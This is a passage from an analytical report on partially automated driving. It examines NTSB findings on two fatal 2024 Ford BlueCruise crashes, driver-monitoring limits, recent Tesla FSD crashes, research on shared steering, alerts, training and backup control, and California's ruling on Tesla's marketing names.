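Wang and Zhou's recordings leave out drivers who never took over, but crash investigators see many of them. The most detailed evidence comes from two fatal crashes in early 2024, eight days apart, which the NTSB reconstructed from the cars' data. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise 1.0 in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved. Both driver monitoring systems classified the driver as attentive throughout the last 5 seconds before impact.

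### San Antonio: brief looks at the road

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. The NTSB could not determine why. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times Texas's legal limit, so he may have passed out.

The road was straight, dry and lit, and there was little traffic. Drivers could see the Honda from about 400 metres (1,300 feet) away, and at least some of its rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford avoided the Honda by quickly changing lanes. The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man following directions to a charging station, had about 12 seconds to do the same.

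| Time before impact | What happened | Distance from the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | Alert for looking away | 970 m |
| 12 s | The Honda comes into view | 400 m |
| 8 s | Another alert for looking away | 270 m |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Looks at the centre screen (1.4 s) | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Looks ahead (0.4 s) | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Looks at the centre screen (1.6 s) | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Looks ahead (0.4 s) | 53 m |
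| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Looks at the centre screen (1.0 s) | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 s | Looks ahead (0.2 s) | 7 m |

The distances assume a steady 74.7 mph (120 km/h). The car recorded his gaze every 0.2 seconds, so the durations are approximate.

In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road for 1 second in total and at the screen for 4. Each alert meant that he had already looked away for 5 or 8 seconds without a break, depending on where he was looking. The NTSB adds these periods to the 4 seconds and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The earlier alert followed a glance that began 34 to 37 seconds before the crash, so the total covers slightly more than 30 seconds. He may also have looked away at times the data don't cover.

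Each time the driver looked ahead, he did so for at least the 0.2 seconds needed to restart Ford's timer. His longest look at the screen in those last 5 seconds was 1.6 seconds, less than a third of the 5-second limit. NHTSA recommends that in-car devices require no glance longer than 2 seconds, and all three of his were shorter than that, so they showed how little he was watching the road only when taken together.

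Euro NCAP's 3-second limit would have triggered the last alert 2 to 5 seconds earlier, around when the Honda came into view. A cumulative limit might also have triggered an earlier alert, depending on how long he looked ahead between the recorded glances. But the alert he got, 8 seconds before impact, still left enough time to stop. He evidently looked up in response, since the alerts did not escalate, and then looked back at the screen.

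At night, a driver who looks only briefly at a car may not realise it is stationary. During the driver's 0.4-second look from 120 metres away, the Honda's image would have grown by only about 13 percent. Expectations also affect what drivers notice. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which only 1 percent of road scenes contained a hazard. After a brief view, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time.

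That look was also his last realistic chance to stop by braking. To stop in time, he would have had to start braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, within 1.5 seconds of looking up. If he had taken 2 seconds, he would have hit the Honda at about 36 mph (58 km/h). By the time he looked up again, 53 metres away, he could no longer have stopped.

The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he might have glanced at the navigation but was definitely paying attention to the road. He did keep looking up, so he may have believed this.

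The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to his overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors.

The evidence of distraction is strong, but the link to overreliance is an inference. The driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand BlueCruise, so ignorance of the system is an unlikely explanation. But people also read navigation screens when they drive manually, and there are no data on how he behaved without BlueCruise. Investigators also couldn't get records for his second phone.

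### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed, a phone and overreliance

A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a Mach-E driven by a 23-year-old woman hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in a work zone with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra died.

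Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the Ford alerted its driver for looking away. Throughout the last 5 seconds, the system recorded her gaze on the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. The NTSB still found several reasons why she might not have responded.

#### Alcohol

About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of the driver's blood serum. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided this by 1.2, then added the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash. This gave a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. The estimate assumes that her body had absorbed all the alcohol when she crashed, but only a large error would put her below 0.08.

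Another test found the active ingredient of cannabis. Nobody documented when the sample was taken, and the compound can stay in a frequent user's blood long after its effects wear off. The NTSB therefore said only that cannabis may have made her impairment worse.

#### Speed

The shape of the road gave drivers a view of the Elantra from at least 160 metres (524 feet), as long as no other vehicle was in the way. The table compares the speed limit with the Ford's approximate speed, again assuming hard braking.

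| | 45 mph | 71 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first view to impact | 7.9 s | 5.0 s |
| Distance needed to brake to a stop | 25 m | 63 m |
| Time available before braking must start | 6.7 s | 3.0 s |

Three seconds is enough for many attentive drivers, but it leaves little margin. The driver may have had even less, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them. NTSB couldn't determine when the Genesis swerved because the Ford's main BlueCruise module saved only the last 2 seconds before the crash.

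The driver was responsible for the speed, but BlueCruise maintained it. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control can adjust the car's speed to the posted limit, or to as much as 20 mph (32 km/h) above it if the driver chooses, but BlueCruise works without this feature. NTSB inferred that the feature was off because the car was going faster than 65 mph, the most it would have allowed in a 45 mph zone. That inference assumes the car's camera had read the 45 mph signs. The map still listed a limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph, so the car could have been going 30 mph over the posted limit even with the feature on.

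#### A phone in the line of sight

An image from the driver-facing camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows the driver sitting upright with both eyes open. Her left hand, apparently at the top of the steering wheel, is holding a dark, rectangular object that looks like a phone. Her phone records contain no call or text at that moment, but they wouldn't include activity in other apps, and nobody could examine the phone.

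Ford's camera is mounted on the steering column, so it can't see the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. A driver holding a phone there looks in nearly the same direction to read a message as to watch a car 100 metres ahead.

NTSB tested this in another Mach-E, with a driver in a similar position. When he looked at a phone held upright or sideways, the system classified his gaze as on the windscreen. When he looked at markers just below the windscreen, it correctly classified him as looking off the road. The camera could measure the direction of his gaze well enough, but direction alone was not enough to identify what he was looking at. The test shows that the Philadelphia driver could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but it does not establish whether she did.

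#### Overreliance

The evidence of overreliance is weaker. The NTSB couldn't interview the driver or find out how well she knew BlueCruise. It based its conclusion on the earlier alert and on the fact that she seemed to be holding the phone where the camera would not detect it.

According to Ford's data, her eyes were also off the road nearly two minutes before the crash, when she was driving at 77 mph and BlueCruise was available but not yet on. If those readings are right, she was looking away even without the automation. She may also have relied too much on BlueCruise, but she was drunk and had a phone, so she might have crashed in any car.

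The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It listed her speed and Ford's poor integration of speed assistance with BlueCruise as contributing factors. It did not estimate how much each factor mattered.

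Some of these factors probably made others worse. Alcohol can impair the judgement that would stop someone from speeding or using a phone, and speed left less time to recover from a mistake caused by alcohol or the phone. Removing any one factor might have prevented the crash, so the factors' shares of the blame need not add up to 100 percent.

### Why the cars did not brake

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control by design does not respond to stationary vehicles. That left automatic emergency braking as the system that could respond, and it activates only if the radar and camera together establish with high confidence that an object is a hazard. It was switched on in both cars but did not activate in either.

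The Philadelphia data show that the car detected the Elantra only just before impact. Two seconds before impact, its sensors were tracking a moving vehicle ahead and to the right, most likely the Genesis. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, they registered no vehicle in the lane. At 0.4 seconds, they registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking requires 5. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to act on it.

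Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at such speeds. It said it was as cautious about false alarms as the rest of the industry, and a needless emergency stop can cause a crash behind the car. But the owner's manual is confusing for drivers because it says that emergency braking works up to the car's top speed, then warns that darkness and other conditions may reduce its performance.

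The 2022 Mach-E did well in American and European tests of emergency braking, but the fastest of those tests with a stationary car was at about 50 mph (80 km/h), so good results would not have revealed the problem. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the system could do. If the car had been traveling at 45 mph, the system would have been more likely to make the Philadelphia crash less severe.

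Emergency braking can save lives even if it can't prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph that began braking hard 146 feet (45 metres) before a stationary vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph (63 km/h). According to research it cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash falls from about 76 percent at 74 mph to less than 1 percent at 39 mph.

The NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in its new cars to add up short glances away from the road, tell whether the driver is looking at the road or a phone, and give alerts sooner. It also asked Ford to tighten the limits on speeding and to make BlueCruise work only when emergency braking is on, since drivers can currently switch it off. The monitoring and speeding changes address weaknesses in both crashes. Emergency braking was already on in both, so requiring it would not have helped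 unless it could also detect the stopped cars.

### From wheel sensors to cameras

The NTSB had already investigated four crashes of Teslas with partial automation, in Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, and in Mountain View and Culver City, California. It found that inattention caused by overreliance on the automation was part of the probable cause of all four.

| Crash | What NTSB's later report recalls about the driver |
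|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Applied detectable force to the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Was playing a game on a phone |
| Culver City (report published in 2019) | Did not respond to an obvious hazard |
| Delray Beach (report published in 2020) | Did not respond to an obvious hazard |

The figure for Williston amounts to about 1 percent of the time, though the sensor would have missed a hand holding the wheel still.

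In the Ford crashes, the hazard was in plain view, or should have been, for long enough that an attentive driver could at least have started to avoid it. The NTSB also states that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in any of the six crashes, which is hard to reconcile with its admission that it could not find out how much experience the Philadelphia driver had.

Cameras gave investigators much better evidence of where drivers were looking. Without gaze data, investigators often had to infer inattention from a driver's failure to act. But a driver who is watching the road and expects the car to respond, like those in Volvo's track experiment, also does nothing. In the San Antonio crash, the camera data clearly show that the driver was mostly looking at the screen.

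The Philadelphia data are harder to interpret. The driver was facing forward, and the NTSB treats her lack of response as a sign that she was not paying attention to the road. The phone and the alcohol make this likely. Without them, the same gaze data could also have meant that she saw the hazard but expected the car to handle it.

With cameras monitoring them, drivers could no longer pass as attentive just by nudging the wheel. Ford's camera could detect a driver looking down at a phone, but not a driver looking at a phone held in line with the road. The NTSB still considered a camera combined with a wheel sensor better than a wheel sensor alone. It also praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways, whereas Tesla had relied on drivers to choose suitable roads.

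### Two Tesla crashes in 2026

In more recent crashes, drivers often give the first account of what the automation was doing. Two cases from 2026 show how much difference the car's own data can make.

On June 19, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (2026) reports that the driver told police he had the self-driving software (FSD) on. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that he had engaged it, but data from the car also show that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit. It went straight at a junction where the road ended and through traffic had to turn right.

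These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. They are strong evidence that FSD did not set the speed. They don't establish why the driver's foot was on the pedal, which could have been a deliberate choice, a mistake or a medical emergency. They also leave open whether the car should have done more to prevent the crash. In this case the override created the danger, unlike most of the overrides discussed so far, which were attempts to avoid it.

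The case also makes crash statistics harder to interpret. Under Tesla's five-second rule, the Katy crash may well count as an FSD crash, even though it is little evidence of how FSD drives on its own.

The evidence from Fairfield, California, is less complete. Shortly before midnight on October 13, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Flares and cones marked the closure, and emergency vehicles had their lights flashing, according to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026). CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep and the car was in Full Self-Driving mode.

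Dashcam video shows the Tesla driving into the closed lanes and hitting the patrol car. The evidence that FSD was on is mainly the driver's own account. Digital Trends (2026) reports that investigators had not independently confirmed it and that the highway patrol had not released the model or software version. The driver has little obvious reason to lie about being asleep, since it makes him look negligent. But he had just woken up, so he may be wrong about which system was on, or whether it was still on at impact.

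If his account is correct, two safeguards failed. FSD did not stop for the closure, and the monitoring did not get a sleeping driver to respond in time. Tesla's manual says poor lighting, sunglasses or a hat can prevent camera monitoring from working, but nobody has established that this happened in Fairfield. The car may also have issued alerts that he slept through. If FSD was off, the crash would not be evidence of how well either safeguard works.

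The driver in Katy was right that FSD had been on, but he had also floored the accelerator. The Fairfield driver's statement could likewise be true but incomplete. Only the car's logs can establish what the system detected, what alerts it gave and whether the driver touched the controls.

### What selected crashes can say about frequency

The San Antonio crash shows that a driver could look at the road for only 1 of the last 5 seconds before impact without getting an alert in that time. Testing can show that a problem extends beyond one crash. The weakness NTSB found in its phone test probably affects every 2022 Mach-E with the same camera and software, however rarely drivers hold a phone that way.

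Investigators choose crashes partly because somebody died or automation might have been involved. Their cases leave out drives in which a distracted driver looked up in time or the car stopped by itself. Six cases in which the NTSB blamed overreliance therefore can't show what share of drivers rely on the system too much, or how often doing so leads to a crash.

Chance also affects which crashes investigators hear about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB, which had heard about it from a state police officer asking for help with BlueCruise. Without the driver's post and the officer's request, investigators might have taken both for ordinary rear-end crashes. Two similar crashes in eight days could point to a sudden problem or be a coincidence.

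The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that it believed involved driver assistance. Dividing that count by the distance driven would not give a crash rate, because NHTSA does not open a special investigation into every crash. The count also combines different systems and software versions, and probably includes some crashes in which the automation played no part.

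Researchers can't tell from crash files alone whether looking away raises the risk of a crash. They also need to know how often drivers look away when they don't crash. Suppose drivers were looking away in 8 of 10 crashes. If drivers on similar roads look away 20 percent of the time, the odds of looking away are 16 times as high in the crashes as in ordinary driving. If they look away 80 percent of the time, the odds are the same, and the crashes provide no evidence that looking away raises the risk.

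## Designs meant to keep drivers able to take over

The San Antonio driver hardly looked at the road, while most of the drivers who crashed in Volvo's experiment were looking straight at the obstacle and expected the car to avoid it. A remedy for one failure may not help with the other. Engineers have tried having the driver and the car share the steering to keep the driver physically involved, using alerts that point to a hazard, and training drivers to correct their understanding of what the car can do. A more radical idea is to let the person drive and have the automation step in only when needed.

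### Sharing the steering

A driver who has let go of the wheel has to take hold of it again before steering. In many cars, steering switches off the lane centring, so drivers who want to keep it on have a reason not to touch the wheel. Cooperative steering removes that reason by keeping the lane centring on while the driver steers, for example to move to the far side of the lane when passing a lorry. The driver can also feel the system's corrections through the wheel, including those too small to see.

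In the opposite design, steering always switches the lane centring off. The usual argument for this is that it prevents mode confusion, in which the driver is wrong about whether the system is on. A driver who steers should know that the lane centring is off.

Owners don't seem to know whether their system stays on when they steer. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,260 American owners for IIHS. Their cars had Tesla's Autopilot (model years 2015 to 2023), GM's Super Cruise (2018 to 2023), Ford's BlueCruise (2021 to 2023) or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist (2018 to 2023). The researchers showed them a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other, then asked how their own system would respond. Most owners in all four groups said it would stay on, which was true only of the Ford and Nissan systems. A Tesla owner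 who believes this could steer around something, relax, and not realise that the lane centring has switched off.

Many owners were also wrong about hands-free driving. Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist require hands on the wheel, but 45 percent of Tesla owners and 38 percent of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for at least 30 seconds. GM and Ford owners had hands-free systems, but 59 percent and 46 percent of them, respectively, thought the systems were not designed for extended hands-free use. In each of the four groups, 30 to 33 percent said they drove with both hands off the wheel most or all of the time.

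The owners then watched videos in which a car like theirs, with the automation on, caught up with a pickup towing a trailer. In the most hazardous video, the trailer swerved in and out of its lane.

| Owners | Would steer to one side, system on | Would pass and steer to one side, system off | Would have no hands on the wheel, system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (steering switches it off) | 33% | 48% | 9% |
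| GM (steering switches it off) | 33% | 45% | 11% |
| Ford (cooperative) | 44% | 43% | 7% |
| Nissan (cooperative) | 41% | 54% | 3% |

Mueller and colleagues estimated that owners of cooperative systems were 29 percent more likely to steer to one side (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 46 percent), after adjusting for what people said they would do without the system. These owners were also 48 percent less likely to have both hands off the wheel (22 to 67 percent), after adjusting for how often people drove hands-free in general. On an empty road, the two groups of owners hardly differed in how they used their hands.

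This is encouraging but weak evidence for cooperative steering. People were predicting what they would do in a situation shown on video, and those who buy a Nissan may differ from those who buy a Tesla. If the design kept people steering, switching the system on should have reduced steering less among both Ford and Nissan owners than among Tesla and GM owners. But the share of Nissan owners who said they would steer to one side fell by 13 points, about as much as for Tesla and GM. It is also odd that the design could influence owners when most can't say whether they have it, though they may have learned its feel without being able to describe it.

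The main drawback is that drivers have to help steer, which most would rather not do. In each group, between 66 and 76 percent preferred to let the system operate on its own, and only 13 to 18 percent preferred to be involved in the steering. There is also very little steering to share on a long straight road.

### Shared steering against switching

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology compared the two kinds of steering. Twenty-four people in virtual reality headsets steered a simulated car that held 50 km/h (31 mph) on a two-way country road. They had to pull out repeatedly to pass slower traffic.

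In the shared mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and the car followed their combined force. In the switching mode, the automation switched off when the driver pushed the wheel above a small threshold (0.2 newton metres), and switched back on once the driver had eased off for more than a second. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider, and would have hit the rider unless the driver intervened.

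| Measure | Shared steering compared with switching |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations shorter |
| Strongest push on the wheel | 0.57 standard deviations weaker |
| Lowest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 standard deviations longer |

A standard deviation measures how much results typically vary, so these figures don't translate directly into seconds or lives saved. The largest difference is also the least trustworthy, because some of it may come from how the researchers measured it. They stopped timing in the shared mode when the driver's force opposed the automation's, and in the switching mode when the driver gained authority over the steering. They calculated time to collision the same way in both modes, and shared steering's advantage on that measure was much smaller.

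The participants had no pedals, so they couldn't brake. They also knew that the car might fail, and it failed in all eight drives, each of which lasted under two minutes. The experiment therefore tested how well alert people correct the steering, and it can't show whether sharing the wheel keeps anyone alert for a month. George and colleagues used simple versions of both modes and treat their results as preliminary.

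Drivers' feelings were a poor guide to their performance. They tended to report more control in drives where they reacted later, perhaps because a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like driving. They also felt that the car understood them less when its steering force opposed theirs. This matters on the road, where some cooperative systems that stay on while the driver steers push back so hard that owners complain of fighting the wheel. Some manufacturers let the resistance start high and fade quickly as the driver keeps turning.

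### Displays that admit doubt

A driver who wrongly expects the car to brake might act sooner if a display showed that it might not. In the earlier illustration, a driver who put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 had to wait for evidence. A display that raised this estimate to 1 in 100 at the right moment would justify stepping in at once.

In *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 96 interfaces that researchers had tested. Drivers understood the situation better when a display showed the automation's confidence level, the reason for a takeover request, or what would happen if they didn't take over. But 59 percent of the interfaces were for Level 3 and only 15 percent for Levels 1 and 2. Just two of the 96 explained what a sensor failure would mean and what the driver should do about it.

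A confidence display won't warn the driver about a stopped vehicle that the car hasn't detected, and missed detections like this are the failures that matter most here. In the Philadelphia crash, such a display would probably have shown an open road until the last moment.

The car could still show limits that its designers know in advance. For example, Ford could display a symbol whenever the Mach-E is going too fast for its cruise control to respond to stationary vehicles. Drivers would see the symbol for hours at a time on a motorway, so many would probably stop noticing it.

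### Alerts that direct the eyes

Other alerts show the driver where to look. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) describes a University of Twente test of three interfaces. The 37 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h. One interface used only sounds. Another added an icon behind the steering wheel. The third added lights around the windscreen and side windows, which lit up yellow on the side that needed attention and red when the driver had to take over. The seat also vibrated when the lights turned red.

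When traffic was about to merge, the car gave a silent visual alert, using either lights or an icon. Drivers noticed the lights in 19 of 23 cases (83 percent) and the icon in 9 of 22 (41 percent), a statistically significant difference. The lights did not help drivers avoid crashes.

| Interface | Crashes when the driver had to intervene | Average time to take over when the car ahead left the lane |
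|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 7 of 48 (15%) | 4.3 s |
| Sound and icon | 6 of 47 (13%) | 4.9 s |
| Sound, lights and vibration | 10 of 49 (20%) | 5.3 s |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, so the lights may have made no difference to takeovers. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that lights, sound and vibration together startled people. Most of the drivers who named a favourite chose the lights, but 21 of the 37 also found something unpleasant about how they attracted attention. It may be worth keeping only the gentle yellow signal.

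Another result suggests that noticing a hazard isn't enough because drivers may not realize they might have to deal with it themselves. When a car drew up illegally on the right, at least 90 percent of drivers with each interface understood that it might cut in, but only 50 to 58 percent foresaw that they might have to take over.

Spoken words can suggest an action as well as a place. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* describes a Leeds simulator experiment in which 48 drivers supervised a hands-on Level 2 car at 60 mph (97 km/h). The screens went grey for about 4 seconds. When the picture came back, a stationary vehicle was 3 seconds ahead and a lorry blocked one of the lanes beside it. Drivers heard "left" or "right" in the matching ear, or "look" in both.

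| Warning | First steering movement | First movement in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the free lane | 0.51 s | 94% |
| Side of the hazard | 0.55 s | 95% |
| "Look" | 0.93 s | 86% |

The difference of about 0.4 seconds between "look" and the free-lane warning equals 11 metres of travel at that speed. Part of the difference is because the word came up to 0.6 seconds before the picture, and timing started with the picture. This early notice helped much more when the word indicated which way to go.

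These drivers expected a hazard every time and had practised what each word meant. In an unfamiliar car, "left" could mean that the danger is on the left or that the driver should steer left, and a wrong guess could cause a crash. The free-lane version is probably better because drivers found it less demanding and it names the action directly.

All directional alerts depend on the car detecting the hazard. But a car can reasonably warn at a lower level of confidence than it needs for emergency braking, since an unnecessary light does less harm than stopping unnecessarily. Drivers would then get a warning in some cases where the car would otherwise fail silently, but they would also get more nuisance alerts.

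### Training that has to last

Training helps drivers who misunderstand the car or have never practised taking over. But Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers tend to forget limitations they never encounter on the road, so a single lesson when the owner collects the car is poor preparation for a failure three years later.

The best-known proposals come from 21 specialists who met in Wisconsin in May 2023. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2024) summarises their discussion. The specialists wanted to reach drivers in the first few hours of use, before bad habits form, and again at services or while the car is charging. The car could explain a limitation when it becomes relevant and unlock features as the driver completes lessons. Insurers could reward drivers who qualify on their own car.

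These are suggestions to test, and the workshop produced no data on whether they work. The participants noted that better lessons won't help people who don't take them. A lesson at the dealership also doesn't reach people who rent the car, buy it second-hand or borrow it from a relative, and a software update can make the lesson out of date. Seat-belt campaigns worked with one simple message, but automated features differ from car to car.

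Practice can give drivers experience of failures that they rarely meet on the road. Wang, He and colleagues' participants met seven silent failures in a simulator, including the practice one. An owner who drives 10,000 miles a year in a car that fails once every 10,000 miles would need about seven years to meet that many. The workshop's participants also saw promise in virtual reality, which lets people experience a failure safely. Repeated practice is probably worth an hour of an owner's time, but Wang and colleagues' drivers sometimes failed to take over even after it, so it can't replace a car that can detect a stopped lorry.

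### The person drives, the automation waits

All these remedies leave the driver supervising the automation. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested the reverse. The person drives, a camera tracks their eyes, and the automation takes the controls only when they look away for too long. In a less intrusive version, it takes over only if the car is also about to leave the road or hit something.

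The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to supervise automation, drive with one of four kinds of backup, or drive an ordinary car. Each drove a simple desktop simulator at about 70 km/h (43 mph) for under three minutes while remembering numbers that appeared on a laptop. The automation could not detect the fallen tree that blocked the road after one minute or the stalled motorcycle that blocked it after two.

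| Group | Encounters with a hazard | Driver did not respond | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off the wheel | 26 | 12 (46%) | – |
| Supervising, one hand on the wheel | 26 | 4 (15%) | – |
| Driving with backup | 102 | 3 (3%) | 45 (44%) |
| Ordinary driving | 24 | – | 0 |

Cabrall and colleagues emphasise the fall in missing responses, from 31 percent among all the supervisors to 3 percent with backup. The comparison is rough because they judged supervisors by their steering and braking, but with backup they counted only collisions in which the experimenter saw no attempt to avoid the hazard. The eye-tracking data are better evidence. Drivers with backup, who still had to drive, kept looking at the road about as much as usual. The software classified them as visually distracted 54 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent in ordinary driving and about 75 percent for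 supervisors.

The collisions are a serious problem for the design as tested. In 19 of the 45, the driver was trying to avoid the hazard but couldn't get control back from the automation. The researchers attribute another 18 to malfunctions. Because of a software error, drivers had to look ahead for 4 seconds instead of 2 before the system classified them as attentive, and the motorcycle appeared only about 2 seconds ahead. To be usable, the backup would have to return control as soon as the driver brakes or steers.

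The less intrusive version drove for 17 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the version that responded to the eyes alone. Drivers also preferred the less intrusive version when a display showed the backup's status. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that it was no less safe, based partly on how long the car spent off the road. But it had 33 collisions in 50 encounters, while the eyes-only version had 12 in 52. Even if malfunctions caused many of these collisions, the difference needs to be explained before the two versions can be considered equally safe.

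The researchers hid the automation from half of the backup groups, since people can't rely on help they don't know about. Hiding it made no clear difference, but three minutes is too short for overreliance on a backup to develop. A manufacturer would also struggle to keep such a feature secret from customers.

Simple backup systems have a better record on real roads than in this simulator. Automatic emergency braking, which stays in the background while a person drives, prevents many rear-end crashes. Tesla's latest software goes further by letting Full Self-Driving (FSD) take over from a heavily distracted driver. But the owner can also leave FSD on for the whole trip and go back to supervising it.

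### More involvement, or no need for rescue

The best argument for involving the driver more is that an attentive person can see hazards the car can't detect. Involving the driver also works with the sensors cars already have and keeps the driver's skills in use. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the system stay on only if the driver steers regularly, which would also remind people that the car doesn't drive itself. Many owners would dislike this, and some would switch the system off. Those who did would lose comfort but perhaps little safety, since there is no good evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar features already prevent.

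Keeping drivers involved has limits too, since some of Volvo's drivers hit the obstacle even with their hands on the wheel. The strongest case for the alternative is that if people are bad at taking over within seconds, engineers should build cars that never need them to. Waymo's crash record suggests that this is possible on the roads where its driverless cars operate.

A car that frees the driver from watching has to detect when it is reaching its limits and stop safely if nobody responds. This is much harder to engineer than a system the driver supervises, and so far it works on fewer roads. Level 3 solves only part of the problem, because a takeover request helps only if the car detects that it needs help.

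A manufacturer could offer both arrangements in one car, with shared steering on ordinary roads and no supervision on selected motorways. It would then have to make the change between them unmistakable, because some drivers in Novakazi and colleagues' experiment lost track of which system was on. Until a car can handle its own failures on a given road, it is safer to keep the person driving there. If the car steers itself for an hour and then needs the driver to take over within 3 seconds, the driver has had too little to do to stay attentive and has too little time to respond.

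## Rules on marketing, driver monitoring and responsibility

Manufacturers are mostly free to choose how much a partly automated car involves its driver. Governments and courts have more say over what a company may call its system, how closely the car must monitor the driver, when a weak safeguard counts as a defect, and who pays after a crash. No good evidence yet shows that any of these rules has made drivers better at taking over. Several are very new, and a rule can change a system's name or alerts without changing what drivers do in an emergency.

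### What a company may call its system

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend the licences that carmakers and dealers need to do business in the state. In November 2023 it used that power to bring a false advertising case against Tesla. From May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do that then and still can't, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

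After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge agreed that the names were misleading and proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. The judge placed "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", Electrek (2026) reports. The DMV adopted the findings that December but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and said it would suspend the dealer licence only if Tesla failed to deal with the name "Autopilot" within 60 days.

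The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 17, 2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted the change. In the Ipsos survey, though, adding "Supervised" did not reduce the total share of wrong answers.

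Tesla has also sued, asking a Los Angeles court to reverse the order and restore its right to use both old names, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

In a filing on February 13, Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use either feature "without seeing clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". It has made similar arguments to federal regulators and in other court cases. This defence has some force, because people do learn that the driver must watch the road when someone tells them, as nearly all of Singer and Jenness's participants did. But telling people this doesn't stop them from expecting too much of the car.

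The law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects to the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" correctly describes only a system whose user does not need to pay attention. If that is right, the name is a contradiction, because a user who must supervise the system has to pay attention.

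Smith's argument is strong evidence of how the industry uses the term, but weaker evidence of what buyers understand, which also matters in a case about misleading advertising. In the Ipsos survey, most people who were wrong about Full Self-Driving had not taken the name literally.

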